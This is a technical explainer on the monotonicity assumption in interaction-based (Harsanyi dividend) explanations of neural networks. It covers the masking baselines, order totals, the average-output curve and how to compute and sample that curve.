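# The monotonicity assumption in interaction-based explanations of neural networks

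## Background: masking an input and splitting the output into interactions

Interaction-based explanation describes what produced a neural network's output on a particular input. It divides the input into parts, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and writes the output as a sum of numerical effects, each belonging to a group of parts that act together. An input with ten parts has 1,024 possible groups, so the description helps a reader only if most of the effects are close to zero. The monotonicity assumption is one of the conditions researchers have proposed to explain why most effects would be that small. Under this assumption, the average output over all ways of leaving a given number of parts visible does not fall as that number grows.

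### Why a score per word is not enough

Many explanation methods give each word a single number. Shapley values do this by averaging a word's effect over every possible order of revealing the words, and LIME by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input. According to *SPEX* (2025), such methods do not consider interactions.

A list of scores for single words has no entry for an effect that comes from a pair of words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone, so if a network has learned the idiom, most of the push towards "beginner" comes from the pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, distinguish attributions, which score single features, from interactions,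 which score what a group of features contributes beyond its members' separate contributions.

### Masked inputs and the output score

An input variable is a unit of the input that the analyst can mask. In text it may be a token, a word or a phrase, and in an image it is usually a patch. The analyst picks n variables and leaves everything else as fixed context. For multiple-choice questions, Qin and colleagues use the words of the question and answer options as variables and treat the prompt template as fixed context. They use whole words because different models split the same word into different tokens, which would make the models hard to compare.

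Masking a variable means replacing it with a baseline value that stands for "no information". For a language model, the analyst usually replaces the word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, with a fixed vector. Qin and colleagues replace "green" with a dedicated mask token, so the model still receives a five-word sentence with a blank in the fourth position. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) mask part of a 3D point cloud by moving its points to the centre of the cloud. The choice of baseline affects the resulting numbers.

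A masked input keeps the variables in a set S and replaces the others with their baseline values. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ masked inputs, from the one with every variable masked to the original input.

The method also needs a single number to explain. This is the output score v, usually the log odds of a target token:

v = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to the target. The score is 0 when p is 50%, about 2.2 when p is 90% and about −2.2 when p is 10%. It has no upper or lower limit, which suits a method that adds effects together. The target differs from paper to paper: Qin and colleagues use the correct answer, while Zhang and colleagues use the token that the model itself predicts next. Since only changes in the score matter, it is convenient to measure from the fully masked input. So u(S) stands for v with the variables in S unmasked minus v with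 everything masked, and u of the empty set is 0.

### The interaction effect

The effect of a group S, its Harsanyi interaction, is an alternating sum of u over all subsets T of S:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

Here |S| is the number of variables in S. For a single variable a, this gives just u(a). For a pair it gives u(ab) − u(a) − u(b), the part of the joint output that the two variables do not produce separately. For three variables it is

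I(abc) = u(abc) − u(ab) − u(ac) − u(bc) + u(a) + u(b) + u(c)

The plus signs at the end are needed because each variable belongs to two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its own effect once too often. Some papers write the formula with v in place of u. The result is the same for any non-empty group, because the fully masked score is added as many times as it is subtracted and cancels out.

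Suppose the target token is "beginner", the two variables are "green" and "hand", and the rest of the prompt is background. The scores below are invented.

| Words kept | Probability of "beginner" | v | u | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.8% | −4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 2.9% | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "hand" | 2.2% | −3.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| both | 77% | 1.2 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The two words raise the score by only 0.5 and 0.2 on their own, but by 5.2 together. The remaining 4.5 is the interaction effect of the pair, which disappears if either word is masked.

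Giving each word a single score hides the interaction between "green" and "hand". *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that a variable's Shapley value is the total it receives when each interaction effect is split equally among the variables in the group. "Green" therefore gets 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 and "hand" gets 0.2 + 2.25 = 2.45. The two scores would be the same for a network that had not learned the idiom, in which "green" alone added 2.75 and "hand" alone added 2.45.

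Effects can also be negative. In a network that classifies point clouds of motorbikes, Ren and colleagues report that the light and the front wheel together usually raised the score, while the front wheel, back frame and mid frame together usually lowered it.

### Universal matching, and why it proves little

Add up the effects of all the groups that lie inside S and the total is exactly u(S):

u(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

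Researchers call this the universal matching property. It holds for all 2ⁿ masked inputs at once. In the example, 0.5 + 0.2 + 4.5 = 5.2.

We can compute I(S) for single variables first, then for pairs, then for triples, and so on. At each step, I(S) is what remains of u(S) after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside S. Adding those effects back to I(S) therefore gives u(S).

The algebraic proof comes to the same thing. Substitute the definition of I(T) into the sum and ask how often u(L) turns up, for some fixed subset L of S. It turns up once for every group T that contains L and lies inside S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of variables beyond those in L and a minus sign if the number is odd. If S has d variables that L lacks, there are C(d, j) groups with j extra variables, where C(d, j) is the number of ways of choosing j things from d. The total coefficient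 of u(L) is then

Σ C(d, j) · (−1)^j, for j from 0 to d, which equals (1 − 1)^d

That is 0 whenever d is at least 1. Only L = S survives, with coefficient 1.

This argument doesn't depend on the outputs coming from a network. If a random generator assigns a number to each of the 1,024 subsets of ten variables, the 1,024 effects computed from those numbers will still reproduce them exactly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present the alternating sum under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform, and define it for any real-valued function of subsets. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that no other assignment of effects to groups matches every masked output. The decomposition is in effect a change of coordinates that lists the same information by group instead of by masked input. Because the effects would match the outputs of any function, the match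 is not evidence about how the network works.

Papers in this field sometimes draw conclusions that the matching property does not support. Qin and colleagues, for instance, conclude from the matching theorem that interactions are the detailed patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. The theorem does not establish this, as one of their own findings shows. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a prompt template, the effect of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs", "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, even though matching is exact under both templates. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, are more careful and write that matching is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

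The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who gain by acting together might divide the gain. The economist John Harsanyi introduced it in 1959 and developed it in 1963. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces the history. In game theory, the variables are players, u(S) is what a coalition S can earn, and I(S) is the coalition's "dividend", the surplus that the smaller coalitions within it do not account for. Harsanyi wanted a way to share out earnings, and the formula gives dividends for any table of earnings. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied the dividends to neural networks and later formulated the monotonicity assumption.

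### AND and OR interactions

The interactions so far are AND interactions, whose effects appear only when all the group's variables are present. But some evidence is redundant. In "The service was terrible and the food was awful", an example from Qin and colleagues, either adjective is enough to signal a negative review. An OR interaction acts when at least one of its variables is present. Its formula is the same alternating sum, except that T is masked rather than kept in each input and the whole sum is negated. AND interactions can also express an OR, but they need many more terms. "a or b" equals a + b − ab, which has three terms, and an OR over ten variables has 1,023. The combined AND-OR model therefore splits the output score into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and explains each with its own kind of interaction. The score on a masked input is then the fully masked score plus the effects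 of all AND groups contained in S and all OR groups that share at least one variable with S.

This flexibility means that the decomposition is no longer unique. Chen and colleagues prove that matching holds however one splits the score, so the analyst needs another rule, usually to prefer the split with the smallest total of absolute effects. Even with that rule, the result can vary. When Chen and colleagues ran such an extraction twice on the language model BERT, with the same sentence but different starting values, the two sets of strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%.

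### Order, salient interactions and sparsity

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in its group, so the "green hand" effect has order 2. An interaction is salient if its absolute effect exceeds a threshold τ, and an explanation is sparse if few of the possible interactions are salient.

Researchers set the threshold τ differently. Ren and colleagues use 5% of the largest absolute effect on the given input. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the gap between the intact and fully masked scores, averaged across inputs. A count of salient interactions is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and counts from different papers are not directly comparable.

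The method is useful only when the interactions are sparse. Ten variables give 1,024 subsets, including the empty one, and twenty give more than a million. A table of 1,024 effects is no easier to understand than a table of 1,024 outputs. According to *Learning to Understand* (2024), finding the 2ⁿ coefficients also becomes tractable when the function is sparse and its interactions involve few inputs.

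The reported counts of salient interactions are low. For three language models with ten selected words per sentence, Ren and colleagues found about 30 to 50 on average out of 1,024. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that the usual number is 50 to 150 per prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested image, language and point-cloud networks and report averages between 10.2 and 79.1, depending on the model. Their language models had 2,048 candidate AND and OR effects. When they kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input, the resulting sum closely matched the network's output across all masked versions, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of about 0.997.

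These results are respectable, but some of the sparsity in the AND-OR figures comes from the procedure used, which searches for the decomposition with the smallest total effect. Also, for an input with ten variables, replacing 1,024 outputs with 100 effects is a substantial compression of roughly ten to one, but 100 effects are still a lot for a person to read.

Unlike matching, sparsity can fail. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network whose output on each masked input contains independent random noise. An interaction of order k adds up 2^k noise terms, so its variance is 2^k times that of a single term. At order 10, the standard deviation is 32 times as large, and hardly any effect will be near zero. An arbitrary table of numbers lacks sparsity, so there must be a reason when a trained network yields few salient interactions. Ren and colleagues look for that reason in the task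 rather than the architecture. They argue that a network that must give sensible answers on partly hidden inputs will usually end up with sparse interactions.

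## What the monotonicity assumption says and does not say

The masked versions of an input can be grouped by how many variables remain visible. With ten variables, one version has none visible, ten have one, 45 have two, and so on. ū(m) is the mean of u(S) over all versions with m visible variables. Plotting ū(m) against m gives the average-output curve, which starts at ū(0) = 0 and ends at ū(n), the intact input's score minus the fully masked input's score.

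Ren and colleagues state the monotonicity assumption as

ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m

so the average output never falls as more variables become visible. The assumption concerns averages only. It puts no condition on any single interaction effect, which may be negative. It also allows one masked input to score lower than another that shows fewer variables, since, as Ren and colleagues point out, some of the extra variables may be irrelevant to the classification or may count against it.

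The monotonicity assumption can hold even when unmasking a particular word lowers the score. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) quotes a review that calls a film "not a bad movie". A classifier reads it as positive, although LIME gives both "not" and "bad" strongly negative scores. Add "superb" as a third variable and suppose, with invented numbers, that the score for "positive" starts at 0 and changes by −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 4 for "superb", plus an interaction effect of 4 when "not" and "bad" are both visible. With one word visible, the average score is about 0.33. With two visible, the scores are 3, 1 and 2, which average 2, and with all three the score is 5. The average rises at each step, even though unmasking "bad" when only "superb" is visible lowers the score from 4 to 2. Without "superb", the averages would be 0, −1.5 and 1, and the assumption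 would fail.

### What the assumption is about

The assumption holds or fails for a particular combination of network, input, target, choice of variables and baseline values, not for a network alone. The target matters because, in a two-class problem, the log odds of one class are the negative of the log odds of the other, so if the curve rises for "positive", it falls for "negative".

The baseline can matter just as much. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, study the function w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4. The correct baseline values are 2 and 3, because setting either variable to its baseline makes the product zero. With these values and a positive w, the average-output curve is 0, 0, w, which never falls. They then compute the effects with the wrong baseline values, 1 and 1, and get −4w and −3w for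 the single variables and 6w for the pair. The curve becomes 0, −3.5w, −w, so the assumption fails for the same function and input.

Later papers describe the same condition more loosely. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) both call ū(m) the "average classification confidence", and Lou and colleagues write that further variables provide, on average, more evidence for the prediction. "Confidence" suggests a probability, but ū(m) is normally an average of log odds, and average log odds and average probability can move in opposite directions. Suppose three masked inputs with one visible variable all have log odds of 1, and the three with two visible variables have log odds of 12, −3 and −3. The average log odds rise from 1 to 2, while the average probability drops from 73% to about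 37%, so a check run on probabilities tests a different condition.

### The curve in terms of interaction effects

Let A(k) be the order total for order k, the sum of the effects of all groups of k variables, with their signs. The curve depends on the interaction effects only through these totals:

ū(m) = Σ [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] · A(k), summed over k from 1 to m

This follows because u(S) is the sum of the effects of all the groups inside S. In the average over sets of size m, each group's effect is therefore multiplied by the share of those sets that contain the group. A set of size m that contains a given group of k variables must draw its other m − k members from the n − k variables outside the group, so C(n − k, m − k) of the C(n, m) sets contain it. That share simplifies to C(m, k)/C(n, k). It is the same for every group of order k, so we can add up the effects of that order and multiply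 the sum by the share.

The weights fall quickly as order increases. When five of ten variables are visible, a given variable is among them 50% of the time, a given pair 22%, and a given triple 8%, while a given group of five is visible in only one of the 252 possible sets. High-order interactions therefore affect the curve mainly at its right-hand end, and the interaction of order n affects only the last point.

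The formula also runs backwards:

A(k) = C(n, k) · Σ (−1)^(k − j) · C(k, j) · ū(j), summed over j from 0 to k

For pairs, this gives A(2) = C(n, 2) · (ū(2) − 2ū(1)). The curve and the list of order totals therefore contain the same information. For ten variables, each consists of ten numbers, while describing all the interaction effects takes 1,023.

### One more variable in a random context

Shuffle the variables and unmask them one at a time. The first m variables form a random set of size m, and the first m + 1 form a random set of size m + 1. The expected change in the score when the next variable appears is therefore

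ū(m + 1) − ū(m) = average of u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)

where the average runs over all sets S of size m and all variables i outside S. Game theorists call u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) the marginal contribution of i to S. It equals the sum of the effects of all the groups that consist of i and any variables from S, including i alone.

Monotonicity thus requires that at each of the n stages, the next variable in a random order does not lower the score on average. Since C(m + 1, k) − C(m, k) = C(m, k − 1), we can write the n requirements as inequalities on the order totals:

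Σ [C(m, k − 1) / C(n, k)] · A(k) ≥ 0, for each m from 0 to n − 1

The first three are easier to read written out:

- A(1) ≥ 0
- A(1)/n + A(2)/C(n, 2) ≥ 0
- A(1)/n + 2A(2)/C(n, 2) + A(3)/C(n, 3) ≥ 0

Each fraction A(k)/C(n, k) is the average effect of a group of order k. The first inequality requires the average effect of single variables to be zero or positive. The second allows the average effect of pairs to be negative, as long as it is no larger in size than the average effect of single variables. With ten variables and an average single-variable effect of 0.5, the effects of the 45 pairs can total as low as −22.5 without making the curve fall at its second step.

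The inequalities rule out any fall in the curve, but they do not limit how sharply it may bend. The bending can be expressed through interactions between pairs of variables. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measure how much the presence of variable j changes the marginal contribution of variable i, averaged over all contexts of a fixed size m. (They call m the "order", so it counts the context variables, not the members of an interacting group.) Averaging their measure over all pairs as well gives ū(m + 2) − 2ū(m + 1) + ū(m), the change in slope between two neighbouring steps. They found across many architectures that such interactions are strong in very small and very large contexts and weak in between. This finding is about magnitudes, so it doesn't determine the shape of the curve, which also depends on how far positive and negative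 interactions offset each other.

### A worked example

To illustrate the assumption, Ren and colleagues use a function of five variables, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked:

v = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂ + x₃

Each term is an interaction with effect 1, and x₄ and x₅ appear in none of them. There are two single-variable terms, two pairs and one triple, so A(1) = 2, A(2) = 2 and A(3) = 1. The formula then gives the whole curve without listing the 32 masked inputs.

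| Visible variables m | From single variables | From pairs | From the triple | ū(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The paper's appendix compares only m = 2 and m = 3, and it gives the average output for m = 3 as 1.8 instead of 1.9. It lists the output as 0 when only variables 3, 4 and 5 are visible, but x₃ contributes 1 there, so the ten outputs add up to 19, not 18. The curve rises from m = 2 to m = 3 with either average.

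The example is also easy because all its coefficients are positive, so unmasking a variable never lowers the output, even before averaging. It shows that irrelevant variables do no harm, but Ren and colleagues also argue that the average can withstand variables with negative contributions. To test that, we can subtract x₄ from the function, so that unmasking the fourth variable lowers the output by 1 in every context. A(1) falls to 1 and the curve becomes 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.3, 2.4, 4, which still rises at every step. If we subtract 2x₄ instead, A(1) is 0 and the first step is flat. If we subtract any more than that, the curve falls at first, so averaging tolerates harmful variables only until they outweigh the helpful ones.

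### Effects that cancel

Only order totals enter the curve, so effects of the same order and opposite sign can cancel without changing it. For example, if four variables each add 1 to the output, u(S) is the number of visible variables and the curve is the straight line 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. If the three pairs that contain variable 1 also have an interaction effect of +c, and the other three pairs have an effect of −c, then A(2) is 3c − 3c = 0 and the curve stays the same for any c.

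With c = 100, masked inputs with two visible variables score either 102 or −98, and masking only variable 1 gives −297, compared with 4 for the intact input. The output does not rise steadily as variables are revealed, yet the function meets the monotonicity assumption as easily as plain addition does. The variation does show in the standard deviation, which at m = 2 is 100 around a mean of 2. Ren and colleagues draw the standard deviation as a shaded band around their curves, but only the mean enters their proof.

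The same construction works with ten variables that each add 1. Of the 45 pairs, 22 have an effect of +c, 22 have an effect of −c, and the last has none. Doing the same for every order up to nine adds 1,010 interactions of any strength to a function that had ten, without changing the curve. A monotone curve is therefore compatible with an explanation that is far from sparse, which is why the sparsity proof also has to limit cancellation.

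Ren and colleagues measure cancellation at order k with the ratio η, which is A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of that order. It is 1 if all the effects are positive and 0 if they cancel completely, as the pairs do in both constructions. Some cancellation is normal, though complete cancellation is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues computed a similar ratio over all orders together and found a mean of 0.376 for language models, so on average more than 60% of the interaction strength cancelled out in the order totals.

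### The weak and the strict version

In 2024, Ren and colleagues stated the condition with "at most", which allows ū(k) to equal ū(k′) when k < k′. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* use the same inequality. Zhang and colleagues formally require ū(k) < ū(k′) whenever k < k′, although in their main text they require only that confidence "should not decrease".

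A plain OR function satisfies the weak version but not the strict one. For the earlier pair "terrible" and "awful", taking the effect as 1, the curve is 0, 1, 1, which never falls but is flat at the last step. The last step is flat for any function that consists of a single OR over two or more variables, because at least one of those variables is already visible when only one of the input's variables remains hidden. The strict version therefore excludes all such functions, even though Zhang and colleagues' own model includes OR interactions.

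The choice between a strict and a non-strict inequality rarely matters for measured curves, because two averages of a real network's outputs are almost never exactly equal. It does matter for toy functions and in proofs that use the condition.

### Other properties called monotonicity

Several older or unrelated properties share the name, and some of them are much stronger. In cooperative game theory, a game is monotone if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is a subset of T, so adding a player never lowers the total (Černý and Grabisch, 2023, *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*). With ten variables, this condition requires 5,120 comparisons between masked inputs that differ by one variable, while the condition on the average-output curve requires only ten comparisons. Every monotone game has a monotone curve, because an average of non-negative contributions cannot be negative, but the "superb"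 example shows that the converse is false.

The two conditions coincide only when the output depends only on the number of visible variables, in what game theorists call a symmetric game. Replacing each output u(S) with the average output over all sets of the same size as S produces a symmetric game, and the assumption is equivalent to that game being monotone.

A game is positive if none of its Harsanyi dividends, here the interaction effects, is negative. Černý, Bok and colleagues (2020), in *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games*, note that such games are also called "totally monotonic", which invites confusion. Positive games are always monotone, since moving from S to a larger set can only add non-negative effects, but monotone games need not be positive. For example, the output of an OR over two variables never falls when a variable is added, yet writing it in terms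 of ANDs gives a + b − ab, which contains a negative effect. Finding negative interactions in a network is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the monotonicity assumption.

Engineers also build networks that are monotone in their inputs, meaning that raising one input variable, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) achieves this from a chosen hidden layer onwards by passing the weights through an exponential function, which makes them positive. This guarantee covers all values of that layer, whereas the assumption about ū(m) concerns a single input sample and how the output changes as the sample's variables replace their baseline values. Even a network that is monotone in all its input variables can have a ū(m) that falls. The function x₁ + x₂ rises with both variables, but at x₁ = x₂ = −1 with a baseline of 0, ū(m) falls from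 0 to −1 to −2.

*MinShap* (2026), a paper on redundant features, uses a condition called null monotonicity, which requires that a feature that adds nearly nothing to a set of features S also adds nearly nothing to any larger set. An idiom violates this condition if one of its words has no effect until the other appears. The average-output curve of such an idiom, 0, 0, 1, still satisfies the weak version of the monotonicity assumption. The paper names leftover interactions between features as a possible cause of violations of null monotonicity.

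Finally, monotonicity can be a requirement on the explanation method instead of the network. Patel and colleagues formulate it as an axiom for interaction indices, the formulas that assign a number to each group of features. If a group's joint marginal effect is at least as large in one model as in another in every context, and larger in at least one context, the index must give the group a higher value in the first model. The axiom extends one that H. Peyton Young proposed for single players in 1985. Patel and colleagues prove that only the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages a group's joint marginal effect over all contexts, satisfies it together with three other axioms.

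The Harsanyi dividend does not satisfy this axiom, because it counts only a variable's contribution when all the others are masked. For example, x₁ contributes 1 on its own both in a model with output x₁ + x₁x₂ and in one with output x₁. When x₂ is visible, x₁ contributes 2 in the first model but still 1 in the second, so the axiom requires x₁ to have a higher value in the first model. Its dividend is 1 in both. Both models nevertheless have average-output curves that never fall.

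## How to compute and plot the average-output curve

An analyst can draw the average-output curve for an input without computing any interaction effects. The analyst chooses a target, a set of variables and a baseline, runs the network on the masked inputs, and averages the scores for each number of visible variables. Only the last two steps are mechanical, and the choice of target, variables and baseline can make a sentence pass the monotonicity check when it would otherwise fail.

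### The target token and the score

The target has to stay the same for every masked input. If the analyst scored whichever token the model ranked first on each masked input, the scores would measure the model's confidence in different tokens, and their average would not be ū(m).

Ren and colleagues tested the assumption on paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. In each paragraph, the target was the first content word after the first 30 words that had no full stop or similar mark in the five positions before it. The input was all the text before the target. They dropped inputs for which the model predicted a word like "the", and kept the rest only if the intact input scored at least 1, 2 or 3 log-odds units above the fully masked one, depending on the model.

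This last filter favours the assumption. It tests the gap ū(n), which is the right-hand end of the curve. The curve starts at 0, so any sentence with a negative ū(n) violates the assumption, and the filter removes all such sentences before anyone counts failures. Anyone who uses a filter like this should report how many sentences it removed.

If an answer has several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined into one score. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities and convert it to log odds. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* defines the score as the sum of the tokens' log odds, although its experiments use only the first token of the response. For two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, in that order, the score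 is 0.4 with the geometric mean (which is 60%), 1.8 with the sum, and 2.2 with the first token alone. When the log odds are summed, the answer's curve is the sum of its tokens' curves, so a steep rise for one token can hide a fall for another.

Log odds and probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions about the same masked inputs, as the earlier example of three inputs showed, because log odds give much more weight to changes near certainty. A move from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 units, as much as a move from 50% to 91%, so a few near-certain masked inputs can dominate an average. The sparsity proof works with any single-number score, so either can be used, but a curve of average probabilities supports conclusions only about interactions computed from probabilities.

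For image classifiers and similar networks, Zhang and colleagues also allow the logit, the number a network assigns to a class before converting to probabilities. Using logits is risky for a language model because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. All the logits can shift by the same amount from one masked input to the next, which changes the average without changing any prediction.

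In single-precision arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which makes its log odds, and therefore the average log odds, infinite. Computing the log odds directly from the logits avoids this.

### The variables and the fixed context

Studies of language models usually use ten variables. Ren and colleagues used ten content words per sentence and left the other words visible. Zhang and colleagues picked ten meaningful words or phrases by hand. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, fewer than ten text segments are often enough to capture how a model reaches its prediction, and the segments can be as long as a sentence.

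Whether the monotonicity assumption holds can depend on whether the input variables are tokens, words or phrases. In the earlier film review without "superb", the assumption fails when "not" and "bad" are separate variables. It holds when "not bad" is a single variable, which gives average outputs of 0 and 1. Merging words into phrases removes the masked inputs that show only part of a phrase, and these are often the inputs with misleading scores. Splitting words into tokens adds inputs with fragments that may mean little alone. An assumption that holds for phrases may therefore still fail for words, even with the same sentence and model.

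Words left in the fixed context still influence the scores. In the "green hand" example, if "green" always stays visible, unmasking "hand" raises the score by 4.7, so the pair's effect looks like the effect of "hand" alone. Changes to the context can also alter the interactions among the variables. Qin and colleagues made small changes to a prompt template without changing the question. In the cases they plotted, 60–80% of the salient interactions changed sign, at least doubled, or shrank by at least half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. The curve may vary less than the individual interactions because it depends only on the order totals, but a published check should still give the fixed text word for word.

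Ren and colleagues also mention choosing variables with significant Shapley values. If "significant" means large and positive, this favours a rising curve, because the words that lower the score stay in the background. Selecting by absolute value avoids this bias.

### The baseline

The common options for masking a word are a mask token, a padding token, a zero or average embedding, and an embedding intended to represent "no information". Mask tokens appear throughout the training of models like BERT, but most models that generate text from left to right are trained without them, so a mask token has no learned meaning for those models.

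Wang and colleagues describe replacing tokens with a mask token as the standard technique. Zhang and colleagues instead replace the embedding of every token in a phrase with the same no-information vector. Ren and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for how they masked words, but it explains only which words they masked. Anyone who wants to repeat their test would have to look for the baseline in their published code.

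No simple baseline is best in every case. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren and colleagues compared five baselines on 20 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small photographs (CIFAR-10). They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, masked random cells, and measured the masked image's interaction strength relative to the original's. They subtracted the strength found in white noise, so a good baseline should score near zero.

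| Baseline | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values sampled to fit the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Of the four older baselines, the average value did best on digits and worst on photographs. The zero baseline scored above 1 on digits, which means masking had added interaction strength. The paper illustrates how this can happen with a bird whose forehead, eyes and beak are replaced by black patches. Together, the patches may form a black line that acts as a new pattern. A row of identical mask tokens could plausibly have a similar effect in a sentence, but an experiment on forty images can't establish that.

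Masked text that is unlike the training data can also produce a rising curve by itself. For example, if each mask token lowers the log odds by 0.3 because it garbles the sentence, and the content of each revealed word lowers them by 0.2 on average, then replacing a mask token with its word raises the log odds by 0.1 on average. The sentence passes the monotonicity check even though its words count against the target.

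An odd output on the fully masked input distorts the curve less. Every u(S) subtracts the same fully masked score, so an error in that score shifts all the later points up or down by the same amount and changes only the first step. For example, if a prompt full of mask tokens happens to make the target likely, ū(1) is negative.

Filling the gaps with plausible words, the text equivalent of the fourth baseline in the table, keeps the input natural but may restore information that masking should remove. For example, if "New" is visible, "York" is an obvious guess for the next word. A stable average also requires several fillings per masked input, which multiplies the computation. Repeating the check with a second baseline is a precaution that requires less computation. If the result changes, it depends on the baseline as well as the model.

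### Baselines tuned to make interactions sparse

The learned baseline did best in the table partly because its training minimised something close to what the table measures. Ren and colleagues define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest salient interactions. They justify this with a theorem about functions that are a single product, like the two-variable function in the previous section. Such a function has one interaction with the right baselines, but can have up to 2^m when m of them are wrong. They argue that wrong values usually make the explanation more complicated, so the simplest explanation probably uses the right ones.

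It is circular to choose baselines because they make the interactions sparse and then present that sparsity as a discovery about the network. Ren and colleagues tested their method on functions with known baselines, and it recovered about 98% of the values in 100 generated functions and 87–92% in a set of functions from earlier work. This is good evidence that the method works when a function consists of a few interactions, as the generated ones did by construction, but it doesn't establish whether a language model is such a function.

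Tuning also affects the curve more directly. Counting the interactions for every candidate baseline would take too long, so the method minimises a substitute. One version penalises each variable's average contribution when few others are visible (up to 20% of the variables for images and 50% for tabular data). The average of these contributions over all variables gives the change between successive points at the left of the average-output curve. The tuning therefore tends to flatten that part of the curve, so a small disturbance can turn a rise into a fall.

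It is safest to choose the baseline before looking at any curve, using a rule that doesn't refer to interactions. If the analyst prefers a learned baseline, comparing its curve with one computed using an ordinary mask token shows how much the tuning affected the curve.

### Running the masked inputs

With ten variables, the network runs 1,024 times. The analyst averages the scores for each number of visible variables and subtracts the fully masked score. To check monotonicity, the analyst only needs to compare neighbouring averages, because if none of them is lower than the one before, the curve can't fall over a longer range.

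These averages use the network's raw outputs. They don't depend on the split into AND and OR effects or on the threshold τ, so analysts who extract different interactions from the same outputs still get the same curve. To remove noise, Ren and colleagues' extraction procedure could adjust each output by up to 4% of the gap between the intact and fully masked scores. The averages use the outputs before any such adjustment.

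Each additional variable doubles the number of runs:

| Variables | Runs per input |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 8,192 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 |

Zhang and colleagues met this limit with image networks. They had divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks, so to test monotonicity they joined 24 of them into 12 neighbouring pairs and left one single, which made 13 variables. For language models, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports 30–50 seconds per input for a complete set of interactions. That time includes extraction work that the curve does not need.

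### Sampling the masks

For larger inputs, Ren and colleagues suggest sampling t subsets of each size and using their mean output to estimate ū(m). This takes on the order of nt model runs instead of 2ⁿ. With 20 variables and t = 100, it takes 1,742 runs if the analyst runs every mask at the four orders that have fewer than 100 masks, which is about 600 times fewer than the full set. With ten variables, it still takes 612 of the 1,024 runs, so sampling is hardly worth the loss of precision.

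Sampling too few subsets can make a rise in the curve look like a fall. Suppose the scores at each order have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. The mean of 100 sampled subsets then has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, and a step, which is the difference between two such means, has a standard error of about 0.28. If the true step is a rise of 0.1, the estimated step will be negative about 36% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the step to 0.05 takes 3,200 subsets at each order.

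A sentence passes only if every step comes out non-negative. When several true steps are small, sampling noise is therefore more likely to turn a real pass into a failure than a real failure into a pass. A sampled check should report the standard error of each step and count any step within about two standard errors of zero as undecided.

### Adding variables in a random order

It is better to sample random orderings of the variables and average the change in the score at each position than to sample each order separately. Each step of the curve is the expected change in the score when the next variable in a random ordering appears, so these averages estimate the steps directly. Sampling each order separately wastes information because it compares one random set of masks with an unrelated one.

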